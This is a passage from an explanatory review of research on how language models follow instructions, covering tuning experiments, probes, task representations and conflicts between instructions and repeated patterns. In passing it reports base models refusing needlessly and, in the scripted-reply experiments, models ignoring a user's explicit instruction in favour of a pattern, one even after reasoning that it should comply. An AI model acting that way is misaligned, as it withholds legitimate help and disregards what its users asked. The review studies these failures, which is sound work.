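| Chess games from the players' ratings | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

When Hewitt and colleagues asked a model tuned on poems how US states got their names, it answered in prose. The exception was the models tuned on chess games, which wrote chess games in reply to almost everything. Hewitt and colleagues tentatively attribute this to how little the openings of chess games vary.

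Some patterns from tuning carried over. The recipe-tuned model began its answer about the states with a hyphen, just as its recipes began with lists of ingredients marked with hyphens. The maths-tuned model ended most of its answers with four hash signs and a number, which is how the dataset marks a final result. These are surface regularities, since they appear whether or not they suit the request. But the rest of the answer about the states did depend on the request, and narrow tuning had not taught the model how to explain state names.

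### Three hand-written rules

If so many kinds of tuning work, the change they make to a base model may be simple. Hewitt and colleagues therefore wrote one by hand. For every possible next token w after the text x, their program computes a score r(w, x), which adjusts the base model's probability:

p(w | x) ∝ p_base(w | x) · e^{r(w, x)}

A score of 0 leaves a token's relative probability alone, a positive score raises it and a negative score lowers it. Three rules determine the scores:

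1. End the response sooner. After n tokens, the token that ends the text gains 15n/250. At 125 tokens this is 7.5, which makes stopping about 1,800 times more likely relative to an unaffected token.
2. Change 15 tokens by fixed amounts. For example, "I" loses 5 and "should" loses 6, because base models used such words to refuse needlessly. Symbols for lists and headings gain 1, as does the exclamation mark.
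3. Avoid repetition. Every token already in the response loses 1.5, which cuts its relative probability to about 22% of what it was.

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons against its instruction-tuned version, about as many as it won after tuning on school maths. Without the first rule it won 10.4%, without the second 16.3%, and without the third 14.3%.

The third rule, a fixed penalty on repetition, is the most relevant here. Hewitt explains in his blog post, also titled *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, that base models often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then kept producing variations on it. The penalty reduces this without any instruction to avoid repetition, so a model's compliance with "do not repeat yourself" could in principle come from a similar habit that operates regardless of the instruction.

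The same penalty would help little with the instruction "Write six symbols alternating between A and B, but end unexpectedly". Once both letters had appeared, it would lower them equally, so the odds between them would not change. It would also make an unused symbol such as C about 4.5 times more likely relative to either letter. These effects would be the same at the third symbol as at the sixth, whether the user wanted a surprise or a regular pattern.

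The adapter doesn't represent the request. Its only link to the instruction is incidental, because the published code starts collecting used tokens at the user's message and so also penalises the instruction's words. Its answers are not very good. Hewitt and colleagues print three and say that only one, about the rules of kickball, really answers the question. Hewitt also doubts that models learn these particular rules during narrow tuning. Still, the adapter shows that a small change that takes no account of what the user wants can turn a base model into a passable assistant.

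### A thin layer of habits or a mapping already in place

One reading of these results is that instruction-following consists of a few simple output habits, such as stopping in time and using an answer's usual format. Zhou and colleagues proposed a similar view, the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, when they introduced LIMA in 2023. According to this hypothesis, training after pretraining changes how a model expresses what it knows and adds little knowledge.

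The scores that An and colleagues report on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning fit this claim. After tuning, the average fell from 59.9% to 56.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 64.9% to 60.5% for Gemma-2-9B. However, these were short tuning runs on general-purpose responses. Hewitt and colleagues note that larger tuning sets often contain chains of reasoning and other behaviour that researchers think is rare in pretraining data, so the claim is much less secure for that kind of training.

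The other reading is that the base model already maps instructions to suitable responses and needs only a small change to produce them. The evidence that base models form instruction vectors supports this, as does a test by Hewitt and colleagues. They measured how often a model assigns a higher probability to an instruction's own response than to the response for a different, random instruction. The base version of Llama-2-7B did so for 80.4% of pairs and the instruction-tuned version for 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Before tuning, a model may assign the right answer a higher probability than other answers but assign an even higher probability to some other text, such as another question.

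But topic alone could account for most of this. A model can assign a higher probability to a tiramisu recipe than to an essay on carbon offsets after a request for tiramisu without tracking any rule. A stricter test would compare two answers with the same content, one formal and one casual, and check whether the instruction "reply formally" changes which one the model assigns the higher probability.

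The two readings are compatible. On both, light tuning adds little, and the second also includes a claim about what the model had before tuning. The adapter makes that claim hard to reject. None of its three rules mentions kickball, so whatever made the answer concern kickball came from the base model. Calling instruction-following a thin layer therefore doesn't settle whether models track rules, because the same question applies to the base model. Its mapping from requests to replies might consist of rules, or of pairings between kinds of request and kinds of reply that were common in its training data. Success on rules that ordinary text doesn't contain would be evidence against the second possibility.

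### Where in the text the instruction acts

The idea that tuning changes expression raises the question of whether an instruction affects how a model reads the input or only how it writes the answer. Waldis and colleagues studied this using five yes/no tasks about grammar, stereotypes, coherent reasoning, world knowledge, and what characters in a story believe. Each prompt contained a text to judge, and they used a linear probe to try to recover the correct judgement from the model's activations, either at the tokens of that text or at the tokens of the answer.

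Each prompt gave the instruction before the text, gave it after the text, or replaced it with four labelled examples. This is a fairly strong contrast, because an instruction that comes after the text can't affect the text's activations.

Even so, the probe's accuracy on the text to be judged varied by at most 0.7 percentage points between the prompts, compared with 2.2 points on the answer. Kendall's tau, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.62 between behaviour and information in the answer tokens, and −0.15 between behaviour and information in the text's tokens.

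The first of these correlations may arise partly because the answer tokens include the "yes" or "no" that the model wrote, so a probe on those tokens can to some extent read the behaviour directly. Waldis and colleagues found that the probe's predictions matched behaviour best in the early layers, where an activation still largely reflects which word is present.

Their interventions are better evidence. When they blocked attention from the instruction to the text to be judged, but let the answer still draw on the instruction, average accuracy fell by only 4 points. Accuracy fell by 13 points on grammar and rose by 6 on the task about characters' beliefs. When they blocked attention from the instruction to everything after it, accuracy fell by 58 points, yet the probe lost only 0.8 points on the text and 3 on the answer.

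A fall of 58 points from an average of about 66% leaves the models far below chance, so they must often have stopped writing the required "yes" or "no". Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that losing this format cue contributed to the fall, and that their design can't separate it from other effects. The comparison between base and tuned models is consistent with the thin-layer reading. Instruction tuning barely changed the information at the text's tokens but clearly increased it at the answer's tokens.

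Blocking the instruction's path to the input should matter little, and blocking its path to the answer should matter a great deal, whether a model tracks a latent rule or matches surface regularities. This pattern therefore does not show that the instruction merely filters the output with no rule involved. A model that tracked the rule could process every sentence in much the same way, keep the rule at the instruction's own tokens, and use it only when answering. Function vectors act at the last token of the prompt, where the answer begins, so they also affect production. A surface matcher would show the same pattern because the wording of the instruction makes certain answers more likely.

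The probe also targeted the correct judgement rather than the instruction, so the tokens of a sentence could encode what the user asked in detail without making the sentence's grammaticality any easier or harder to decode.

An effect on production is even less informative for meta-instructions, because these instructions are about the output in the first place. "Reply formally" gives a model little reason to read the question differently. In the A/B prompt, the model could be using a representation of "break the pattern at the end" or a verbal habit attached to "unexpectedly". Either could leave the first four symbols unchanged and act only at the fifth, where the model computes the sixth.

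## The view that there are many partial mechanisms and no single one

A model may use different mechanisms to follow different instructions. It could produce valid JSON with one set of components and avoid a forbidden word with another. Even a single instruction could involve several mechanisms. To complete the A/B prompt, a model has to alternate the symbols, keep count of them and depart from the pattern at the right place. It might do some of this by tracking a rule and the rest by continuing familiar patterns.

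Researchers have mostly tested this view by looking for its opposite, a general signal that a response complies with whatever the user asked. If models had such a signal, their activations when following an instruction to write valid JSON would have something in common with their activations when following an instruction to write formally. A linear probe trained to detect compliance with some instructions should also work on others.

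### A direction that predicts compliance

In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) looked for this signal before the response begins. They took five types of instruction from IFEval, a public benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The instructions were to include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a word a minimum number of times, end with a given phrase, and include placeholders in square brackets. They paired every type with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé or a joke about programmers.

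Four chat models with up to 13 billion parameters answered the prompts, and a program checked each answer. Heo and colleagues then trained a linear probe to predict success or failure from the activation at the last token of the prompt. They scored the probe by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

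The probe scored between 0.74 and 0.88 on new tasks, but only 0.50 to 0.56 on a type of instruction missing from its training data. More variety in training didn't help. With 23 types, averages for unseen categories of instruction ranged from 0.44 to 0.57. Heo and colleagues conclude that a global instruction-following dimension may not exist, but suggest that models may "know" in advance whether they will comply with a familiar type.

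A simpler explanation for the success on new tasks is that a probe could be recognising the type of instruction and predicting success for the easy ones. Llama-2-7B followed 86% of the instructions to use a word several times and 79% of those to include keywords, but only 19% of those to avoid keywords and 24% of those to end with a given phrase. The third column below gives the score that predicting from the type of instruction alone would achieve, calculated from the success rates that Heo and colleagues report.

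| Model | Probe, new tasks | Instruction type alone | Probe, new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

This comparison assumes that the test on new tasks pooled all five types, as the description of the experiment suggests. If so, the probe never beat a strategy that uses only the type of instruction in the prompt. That strategy would also fail on an unfamiliar type, as the probe did. To show that a model represents whether it will succeed, a probe would have to separate successes from failures within one type.

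Heo and colleagues also added the probe's direction to the models' activations. Compliance rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, while adding random directions lowered it. This is some evidence that the direction affects behaviour, but the gains are small, and the researchers tuned the intervention's strength separately for each model and type of instruction.

### One probe for nine tasks

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, avoided the problem of unequal success rates by giving every task equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses. Their nine tasks covered character counts, word counts, JSON, including a word, excluding a word, topic, sentiment, toxicity and formal or informal register. They studied instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, all small by current standards.

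For each of the nine tasks, specialist probes were trained to tell correct responses from incorrect ones, and general probes were trained on all nine tasks together. The general probes averaged 0.68 in Gemma, 0.72 in Llama and 0.63 in Qwen. The specialist probes ranged from 0.60 to 0.84, and most did better than the general probe for the same model. Their mean advantage was 4 to 8 percentage points.

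This gap is real but modest, and Rocchetti and Ferrara call the general probe's performance "comparable but lower". The averages understate how well both kinds of probe can do, because they cover every layer and position, including positions where no probe could have succeeded. But the general probe's peak performance was also lower than that of the specialist probes.

Probes transferred weakly between tasks overall, with some exceptions. Llama's topic probe, for instance, scored between 0.78 and 0.87 on sentiment and on excluding a word. Probes for counts, JSON and excluded words exceeded 0.9 within the first layers, while those for included words, register, sentiment, topic and toxicity peaked in later layers.

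Rocchetti and Ferrara interpret this as structure coming before meaning, but the tasks of including and excluding words don't fit that division. Both require checking whether a word is present, with opposite answers counting as correct. Models may really handle the two tasks differently, or the datasets may contain different superficial clues.

They then tested whether the tasks depend on shared information, using a method called nullspace projection. A linear probe reads a property along one direction in the activations. If w is that direction, scaled to length one, the following step removes it from an activation x:

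x′ = x − (x · w)w

The old probe can no longer detect the property in x′, but a new one might detect it along another direction. The method therefore trains a new probe, removes its direction too, and repeats until accuracy falls below 55%. The remaining activations lie in the nullspace, where linear probes can barely detect the property.

Rocchetti and Ferrara removed the information for one task in this way and measured how much of its advantage over guessing the probe for another task lost. If guessing is 50% accurate, for example, a probe that falls from 90% to 70% has lost half of its advantage. Most pairs of tasks showed little dependence, and removing the general probe's information barely affected most specialist probes.

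The paper describes these dependencies as causal, but the intervention only changed the input to a second probe. The models didn't generate text from the altered activations, so the experiment shows which probes share information but doesn't show what the models need to comply.

### Responses the models did not write

Rocchetti and Ferrara also tracked accuracy over time. It stayed close to 50% at the tokens between the prompt and the response, rose to 85–95% during the response, and peaked at the token that ends it. They conclude that models monitor their compliance as they write and do little planning beforehand.

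How the dataset was built undermines both parts of this conclusion. Rocchetti and Ferrara collected the responses in advance, from four language models and existing text collections, and ran each prompt with its response through the model under study in a single pass. The incorrect responses were correct answers to a different version of the request, such as a 20-word sentence after a request for five words.

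Later text can't affect earlier activations, so the activations before a response begins are the same whether the researchers attached a correct response or an incorrect one. Half the responses were correct, so a probe at these positions could do no better than chance, however much the model had planned. Its chance accuracy there is therefore not evidence against planning.

The high accuracy during the response may come from how the model reads text. When a request for five words is followed by a 20-word sentence, the model's activations may register the mismatch just as they would in any text a user pasted in. Comparing a request with a response would still be an interesting ability, but it wouldn't show that the model monitors its own writing or uses the comparison to correct it.

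Heo and colleagues did use the models' own responses, but their probe scored only 0.54 to 0.58 on new tasks when applied halfway through a response. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the low scores are a reason to doubt that strong monitoring during generation has been established.

### Different components for different instructions

Interventions that change what a model does are better evidence. *Weight Patching* (2026) identifies the attention heads and neurons that matter most for each of six IFEval tasks and finds limited overlap between tasks. Restoring 2,000 neurons identified on one task usually improved recovery more on that task than on any of the other five. The tasks did share an overall organisation, in which a model forms a control signal from the instruction, routes it and then acts on it. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts*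 (2025) likewise reports some neurons shared by several types of instruction and others specific to one type.

Davidson and colleagues found that the attention heads for instructions partly overlap with those for examples, which also fits a shared organisation with partly separate components.

All of this is consistent with models tracking latent rules. A model could have one internal state for "reply in JSON" and another for "reply formally", each meeting all three criteria for tracking, without having any general signal of compliance. The failure to find such a signal is therefore weak evidence about whether the individual states exist.

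### Representations that appear when the model needs them

Mechanisms can also be partial in time. A model may form a usable representation of a task at one token, lose it at the next and form it again later. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested this on Gemma 3 base models in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, and repeated the main experiments on Qwen3. Their prompts showed a task through question-and-answer examples marked "Q:" and "A:".

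They took two measurements at the formatting tokens, such as the letters Q and A and the colons after them. They tested whether a linear classifier could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt was about. They also copied the activation into a prompt without examples, as Hendel and colleagues had done, to see whether the model would then perform the task.

Once the prompt contained one complete example, the classifier could identify the task almost perfectly at all of these tokens. It remained accurate on nine list tasks that shared a vocabulary, so it can't have relied only on the kind of words in the prompt. But copying the activation worked well only from the colon just before an answer. Copying it from the other formatting tokens restored almost none of the performance on most tasks. The information about the task was present at all of these tokens, but mostly in a form that couldn't make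 another run of the model perform the task.

In 12 of the 14 tasks, the representation at the colon improved as the prompt included more examples. This fairly directly supports the part of the definition of tracking that requires evidence to change the state. The two exceptions were counting how many of three words were colours and counting how many were fruits. The Gemma models themselves got better at counting with more examples, but activations taken after 32 examples recovered less than half of that accuracy.

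Li and colleagues suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate states, which it may not condense into a single vector. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Qwen3 the method also failed on two tasks that don't involve counting, translating into French and picking the first of five words.

The most relevant results for meta-instructions come from prompts that combine several tasks. In one, the model had to give the antonym of the first word, the capital of the second and the French for the third, so that "upper, Greece, artists" became "lower, Athens, artistes". The activation at the colon before the answer usually enabled the model to produce only the first item. When Li and colleagues inserted the colon's activation at a later comma, the model got the next item right less than 1% of the time. An activation from the matching comma in a prompt with examples raised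 that rate to 20–46%, depending on the model, but hardly helped with later items.

The models apparently formed a usable representation of each subtask only when they reached it. Li and colleagues suspect the full representation is spread over the colon and the commas, since the commas alone didn't restore normal performance. When a model had to repeat one operation, such as giving three antonyms, a single activation could sometimes support the whole answer.

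The A/B prompt requires a change of behaviour partway through, so a model might handle it in the same way. Its activations at the second symbol could indicate that the prompt is about an unexpected ending, while the state that makes it break the pattern forms only at the fifth. A researcher who copied activations from the second symbol might then wrongly conclude that the model had no representation of the rule. But these experiments used examples and base models, so it is unclear whether written instructions have the same effect. The instruction vectors found at the end of an instruction suggest that at least some usable information forms earlier.

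### Composite tasks in stages

Models also seem to divide work across their layers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Chain-of-Thought*, studied 15 two-step tasks. In one, the model has to find a word's antonym and capitalise it, so "fast" becomes "Slow". The prompts showed only the final answers, not intermediate results such as "slow".

Yang and colleagues tested where the models picked up each step by blocking attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. When they blocked it from the first layer, the model could not learn the task. When they blocked it from a somewhat later layer, the model often gave the result of only one step, such as "slow". When they blocked it from a still later layer, the model gave the full answer. The four models, which had three to eight billion parameters, seem to have extracted the two steps from the examples at different depths.

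They also copied averaged activations from prompts for the combined task into prompts for each step alone, which contained no examples. They measured the share of the benefit of examples that this restored:

strength = (accuracy with the copied activation − accuracy without examples) / (accuracy with examples − accuracy without examples)

A strength of 1 means that the activation worked as well as examples of the single step. Across six of the combined tasks, strength averaged 0.66 in Llama-3.1-8B, but the two steps of a task often had very different scores. Activations from the antonym-and-capitalise task scored 0.92 for antonyms and 0.24 for capitalisation. The model may represent capitalisation less separately, or the copied activation may have made it carry out both steps, which would count as an error when the prompt asked for capitalisation alone.

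Finally, Yang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, to see which word the model would rank highest if it stopped at each layer. The intermediate answer was typically strongest in the middle layers, and the final answer overtook it later. An order like this is unsurprising, because a model that solves the task step by step must have the antonym before it can capitalise it. The results from blocking the examples are more informative, because the task doesn't require the model to learn the two steps at different depths.

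In a smaller experiment with written instructions, they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 69 prompts that each specified an output format, some content to include, and a tone or style. They blocked attention to these requirements from a given layer onwards, varied that starting layer, and had another language model score the responses. As the block started later, scores for format rose sharply between layers 17 and 20, while scores for content and tone rose gradually. This suggests that a model draws on different meta-instructions at different depths, but the experiment tested only one model, and success may be easier for the scoring model to detect for some kinds of requirement than for others.

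### What the view predicts

A model uses some of the same machinery to follow any two instructions, so the number of mechanisms depends partly on how one counts them. The view is useful only if it predicts results that the other two views don't.

If there are many partial mechanisms, disabling the components that matter most for "reply in JSON" should make the model fail on every paraphrase of that request but still comply with "reply formally". If all instructions relied on one shared state, the model should get worse at both. If the model matched surface patterns, it should fail on some paraphrases and not others, depending on their wording. The results in *Weight Patching* fit the predicted separation between instructions, but the prediction about paraphrases is just as important.

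A model should also be able to follow some parts of an instruction while failing others. With the A/B prompt, it might alternate correctly and stop after six symbols, yet still end with B instead of breaking the pattern. An intervention should then be able to restore the break without changing the rest of the alternation or the length. If the model had a single representation of the whole rule, it would usually follow or miss these parts together. If it relied on surface matching, it could still follow some parts and miss others, but the outcome would depend on how common the phrasing and the resulting sequence are in ordinary text.

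On this view, a model may also handle different values of the same rule differently. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, found that changing a limit from "at most 600" words to "at most 610" could make many of Qwen3-8B's answers fail. In a broader test, GPT-5 complied with 95.9% of the original IFEval prompts, but its score was 18.3% lower, in relative terms, when it had to pass all ten closely related versions of a prompt. Ten independent attempts at the original success rate would produce a larger drop, of about 31%. GPT-5's failures were instead concentrated in certain groups of prompts, which fits a mechanism that handles most variants of an instruction consistently.

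Another test is to combine instructions. If instructions rely on partly overlapping components, some pairs should interfere with each other and most should not. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) tested all 231 pairs from a set of instructions and excluded 15 that were logically impossible to satisfy together. Roughly a tenth of the remaining pairs failed far more often than the success rates of the individual instructions would predict.

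Failure rates for longer lists of constraints are harder to interpret. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), models given eight constraints satisfied each one 40.7% of the time and all eight 5.7% of the time. If the constraints succeeded independently at that rate, models would satisfy all eight less than 0.1% of the time. A general compliance signal could cause successes to cluster this way, but so could pooling results from 15 models of very different ability.

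Uneven interference could also have a surface explanation, because some pairs of requirements seldom occur together in the training text. The partial-mechanism view predicts more specifically that two instructions will interfere more when they depend on more of the same heads and neurons, even if texts that satisfy both are common. Testing this would require measuring interference and overlap in the same model.

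## Behaviour when an instruction contradicts a repeated pattern

When an instruction and the earlier text call for the same output, a model can produce it by following either one. Researchers have therefore put the two in conflict, using the A/B prompt and longer conversations built on the same idea. Models often follow the pattern, some of them after a single contrary example. In some of these experiments, a system that tracked rules and updated them on evidence would also abandon the instruction, so those results are weaker evidence for surface matching than they appear.

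### Results on the alternating sequence

The original A/B prompt comes from a set of 1,428 similar items called Pattern Match Suppression. McKenzie and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the model gave the pattern-breaking symbol a higher probability than the other, so guessing would score 50%. Every model did poorly. The smallest version in every model family except GPT-3 got a few items right. All the larger models scored zero except two versions of GPT-4 and a series of GPT-3 models that OpenAI had trained further on highly rated outputs.

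A score of zero on a two-way choice means that the model consistently picked the option that continued the pattern, which doesn't suggest confusion. McKenzie and colleagues describe continuing the pattern as a distractor task, which is easy and resembles the harder task in the instruction. A small model can do neither task and is sometimes right by luck, whereas a larger model does the easy task instead of the harder one and is reliably wrong. If this is correct, even larger models might learn to do the harder task, and accuracy plotted against size would form a U.

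*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested this on PaLM, a family of Google base models with up to 540 billion parameters.

| Prompt | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 4.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| With a randomly chosen worked example | 2.7% | 1.4% | 7.1% | 24.4% |
| With one fixed worked example | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| With the fixed example and written reasoning | 1.8% | 87.1% | 42.0% | 52.2% |

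The largest model showed no real recovery when the prompt contained only the instruction. The U-shaped curve appeared when the prompt also included a randomly chosen example, but even then the model scored 24.4%, about half of what guessing would achieve.

The fixed example hardly helped. It had six asterisks, then five @ signs, then an unexpected final asterisk, so it illustrated the same rule in an unusual layout. The random examples came from the same dataset as the test items, and some may have closely resembled the sequence the model had to complete. If so, the improvement to 24.4% could partly reflect copying how a similar sequence ended, a possibility Wei and colleagues don't test.

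Adding written reasoning to the fixed example made a large difference, but the effect was uneven across model sizes. The paper's text describes a positive trend with size, but the 8B model did much better than either larger one. The scoring also differed in this condition, because the models had to write out an answer instead of choosing between two.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave the task to newer models that reason before answering, and varied how much reasoning they requested. Claude Sonnet 4 became more accurate as it reasoned for longer. The researchers plot this trend but don't state the accuracies in the text, so the size of the gain is hard to judge. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse with extended reasoning than without it on a task with a similar conflict, which asks for a new ending to a well-known saying, such as "heavy" instead of "fonder"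 after "Absence makes the heart grow".

Success after reasoning is also weaker evidence about internal states. Once a model has written that the last symbol should break the alternation, the rule is in the text just before the answer, so the model no longer has to work it out from the instruction when it chooses the symbol.

### Up to 50 scripted replies

The pattern in the A/B prompt is only five symbols long. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) uses a version in which the pattern can be much longer. The user first gives an instruction, such as to answer every question with "USA", and asks a factual question. The researchers then insert N question-and-answer turns in which the assistant appears to have answered "EU" every time. The user then asks a new question, and the model writes its own reply. The instruction-following rate is the share of trials in which this reply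 follows the instruction rather than the pattern.

The experiments used twelve values of N between 1 and 50, with 35 sets of questions for each, making 420 trials per model and condition. For the main results, the model always wrote its most probable reply, with no random sampling. Thirteen models were tested on thirteen instructions, and three of those models were tested on three more in follow-up tests.

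Five of the main instructions had fixed outputs, requiring the model to repeat the same word or sentence whatever the question. The other eight had varied outputs, asking the model to translate questions into Russian or French, write in a formal or casual style, code in Python or JavaScript, or express a liking or dislike of being helpful in its answers. Most of these are ordinary meta-instructions. In each case the scripted replies did the opposite of what the instruction asked. For example, the replies after an instruction to translate into Russian were French translations.

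| Model | Fixed outputs, average rate | Fixed outputs, N at which rate reaches 50% or less | Varied outputs, average rate | Varied outputs, N at which rate reaches 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26% | 3 | 32% | 4 |
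| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 (no reasoning) | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 2 | 38% | 6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4% | 2 | 42% | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

With fixed outputs, average obedience rates ranged from 1% to 99%. Four models obeyed in half the trials or fewer after a single scripted reply, while Llama 3.3 still obeyed 95% of the time after 50. Half of the twelve values of N are 8 or lower, so the averages reflect short conversations more than long ones. N also starts at 1, so there is no baseline for how often each model obeys with no scripted replies.

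General ability doesn't seem to explain the differences between models. With fixed outputs, the rates had no significant correlation with scores on GPQA, which tests difficult science questions, or IFBench, which tests following precise instructions. With varied outputs, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052), but with only thirteen models, a moderate correlation could easily go undetected. Camassa and Shiller have no firm explanation for the two Llama models, but suggest that Meta's training may have emphasised obeying prompts.

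The paper reports a score of 10% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning on fixed outputs in its main results, but 17% in its comparison of models with and without reasoning. It doesn't explain the difference. Both figures are low, but the gap calls for caution when comparing GPT-5.2's results across conditions.

### Fixed and varied outputs

Eleven of the thirteen models followed the instruction more often when outputs varied, and the average rate rose from 27% to 43%. In the varied tasks, unlike the fixed ones, the model has to use the content of the question, and the scripted replies differ from one turn to the next.

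Camassa and Shiller ran two follow-up tests to separate these factors. In the first, the model had to read each question and label it "science" or "humanities", while the scripted replies were always "economics". This task required attention to the question but allowed only a one-word answer. In the second, the model had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about a random animal or a random piece of geography, while the scripted replies covered the other topic.

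| Instruction | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed outputs | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Label the question | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Write about an animal | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Original varied outputs | 38% | 57% | 70% |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, using the question's content made little difference, but writing varied sentences helped a lot. If GPT-5.2's true rate for fixed outputs is 17%, labelling the question made no difference. Camassa and Shiller conclude that diversity of output is the main source of robustness.

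Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern, following instructions almost perfectly with short, fixed outputs and much less well with varied sentences. The paper attributes Llama's lack of a clear effect to near-perfect scores in both follow-up tests, but 51% and 73% are far from perfect. The conclusion about diversity therefore rests on two models, plus the similar pattern in the main results. The tests also confound diversity with length, because the varied replies were longer. Testing one-word replies that change from turn to turn would help separate the two.

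Camassa and Shiller suggest that low-level copying, for example by induction heads, dominates when the output is a single repeated token, and that a more abstract representation of the task has more influence when the output is longer. This is plausible, but they measured only the models' output, not their internal activity.

### Instructions that agree with a model's training

Two pairs of the fixed instructions used the same two sentences but swapped which one was instructed and which was repeated. In one pair, the model had to write "I love being helpful" against a pattern of "I hate being helpful", or the reverse. On average, models followed the helpful instruction 32% of the time and the unhelpful one 18%. The other pair concerned whether the earth is round or flat, and the rates were 33% for the true sentence and 23% for the false one.

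Claude Opus 4.6 followed 87% of the instructions that agreed with its training and 6% of those that didn't. This gap of 81 percentage points was the largest. The next largest were 28 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 for GPT-5.2, and several models had almost no gap.

The design makes it hard to call this a difference in obedience, because when Opus 4.6 disobeyed an instruction to write that the earth is flat, the pattern it followed was the true sentence repeated. In these four conditions it probably wrote the true or helpful sentence about nine times in ten, whether that sentence was in the instruction or in the pattern, so the content of the sentence seems to have mattered more than where it appeared.

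The gap also varied between models when they had to express a preference in a longer answer. It shrank to 1 point for Opus 4.6 and grew to 48 for GPT-5.2. Kimi K2 was 51 points more likely to follow the instruction to dislike helpfulness.

### Reasoning, warnings and training

Camassa and Shiller tested two models with reasoning before the answer, and both improved. With fixed outputs, GPT-5.2 rose from 17% to 64% and Hermes-4 from 2% to 68%. With varied outputs, GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% and Hermes-4 from 4% to 60%.

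The remaining failures differ in kind. In one of the published examples, Hermes-4 was instructed to translate into Russian, but the conversation contained 43 French translations. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly noted the conflict, decided that the user had probably made a mistake in the instruction, and settled on French. In another example, the instruction was "USA" and the pattern was "EU". The model correctly concluded in its reasoning that it should respond "USA", but then wrote "EU".

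The first example reads like an inference about what the user wants. The second looks much more like copying, because the model wrote that it should follow the instruction, but this had no effect on its answer. These are only two selected examples from one model, and written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produces an answer. Still, they suggest that the same model can fail in both ways.

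The researchers also told models in the opening instruction that a series of scripted replies would follow and that the scripting would stop at some point. They tested six models with the "USA" instruction, running 15 trials for each value of N, with some randomness in the replies.

| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 35% |
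| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

Five models obeyed more often after the warning. Camassa and Shiller attribute Llama's drop to noise, but noise is an unlikely explanation for a fall of 48 points over several values of N. GPT-5.2's starting rate is much higher than its rate in the main results, so the two may come from different settings of the model.

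Training after pretraining also had some effect. OLMo 3.1 is available in versions from three successive stages of this training. The version trained only on sample answers averaged 4% with both fixed and varied outputs. Further training on preferences between answers raised the average to 11% with fixed outputs and 22% with varied ones. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could check, changed nothing. Preference training mostly helped against short patterns. With one scripted reply and fixed outputs, it raised the rate from 43% to 85%, but every version was at zero by 16 replies.

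### Models' predictions of their own behaviour

In a separate run with fixed outputs, Camassa and Shiller asked each model to predict whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern, and then asked the final question. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time on average, but the models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials. Always predicting that the model would not follow the instruction would therefore have been right 73.2% of the time.

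The models also mostly erred by underpredicting obedience. They predicted it in 14.3% of trials, about half as often as it occurred. Llama 3.3 was the extreme case, predicting that it would obey 13.8% of the time but obeying 93.1% of the time, and 20.6% of its predictions were correct. The models with near-perfect accuracy were mostly those that almost never obeyed and predicted that they wouldn't.

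Making a prediction sometimes changed the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of following the instruction fell from 41% to 14%, perhaps because it had just written that it would follow the pattern, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10% to 33%. The predictions are therefore poor evidence of self-knowledge, and they don't show whether a model represented the instruction while disobeying it.

### When switching would be reasonable

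A user who asked for Russian, received 43 French translations and kept asking questions without complaint might well be happy with French. An assistant who joined the conversation at that point would have some reason to continue in French. A model that follows the pattern can therefore be tracking a rule, if the rule is to do what the user currently wants.

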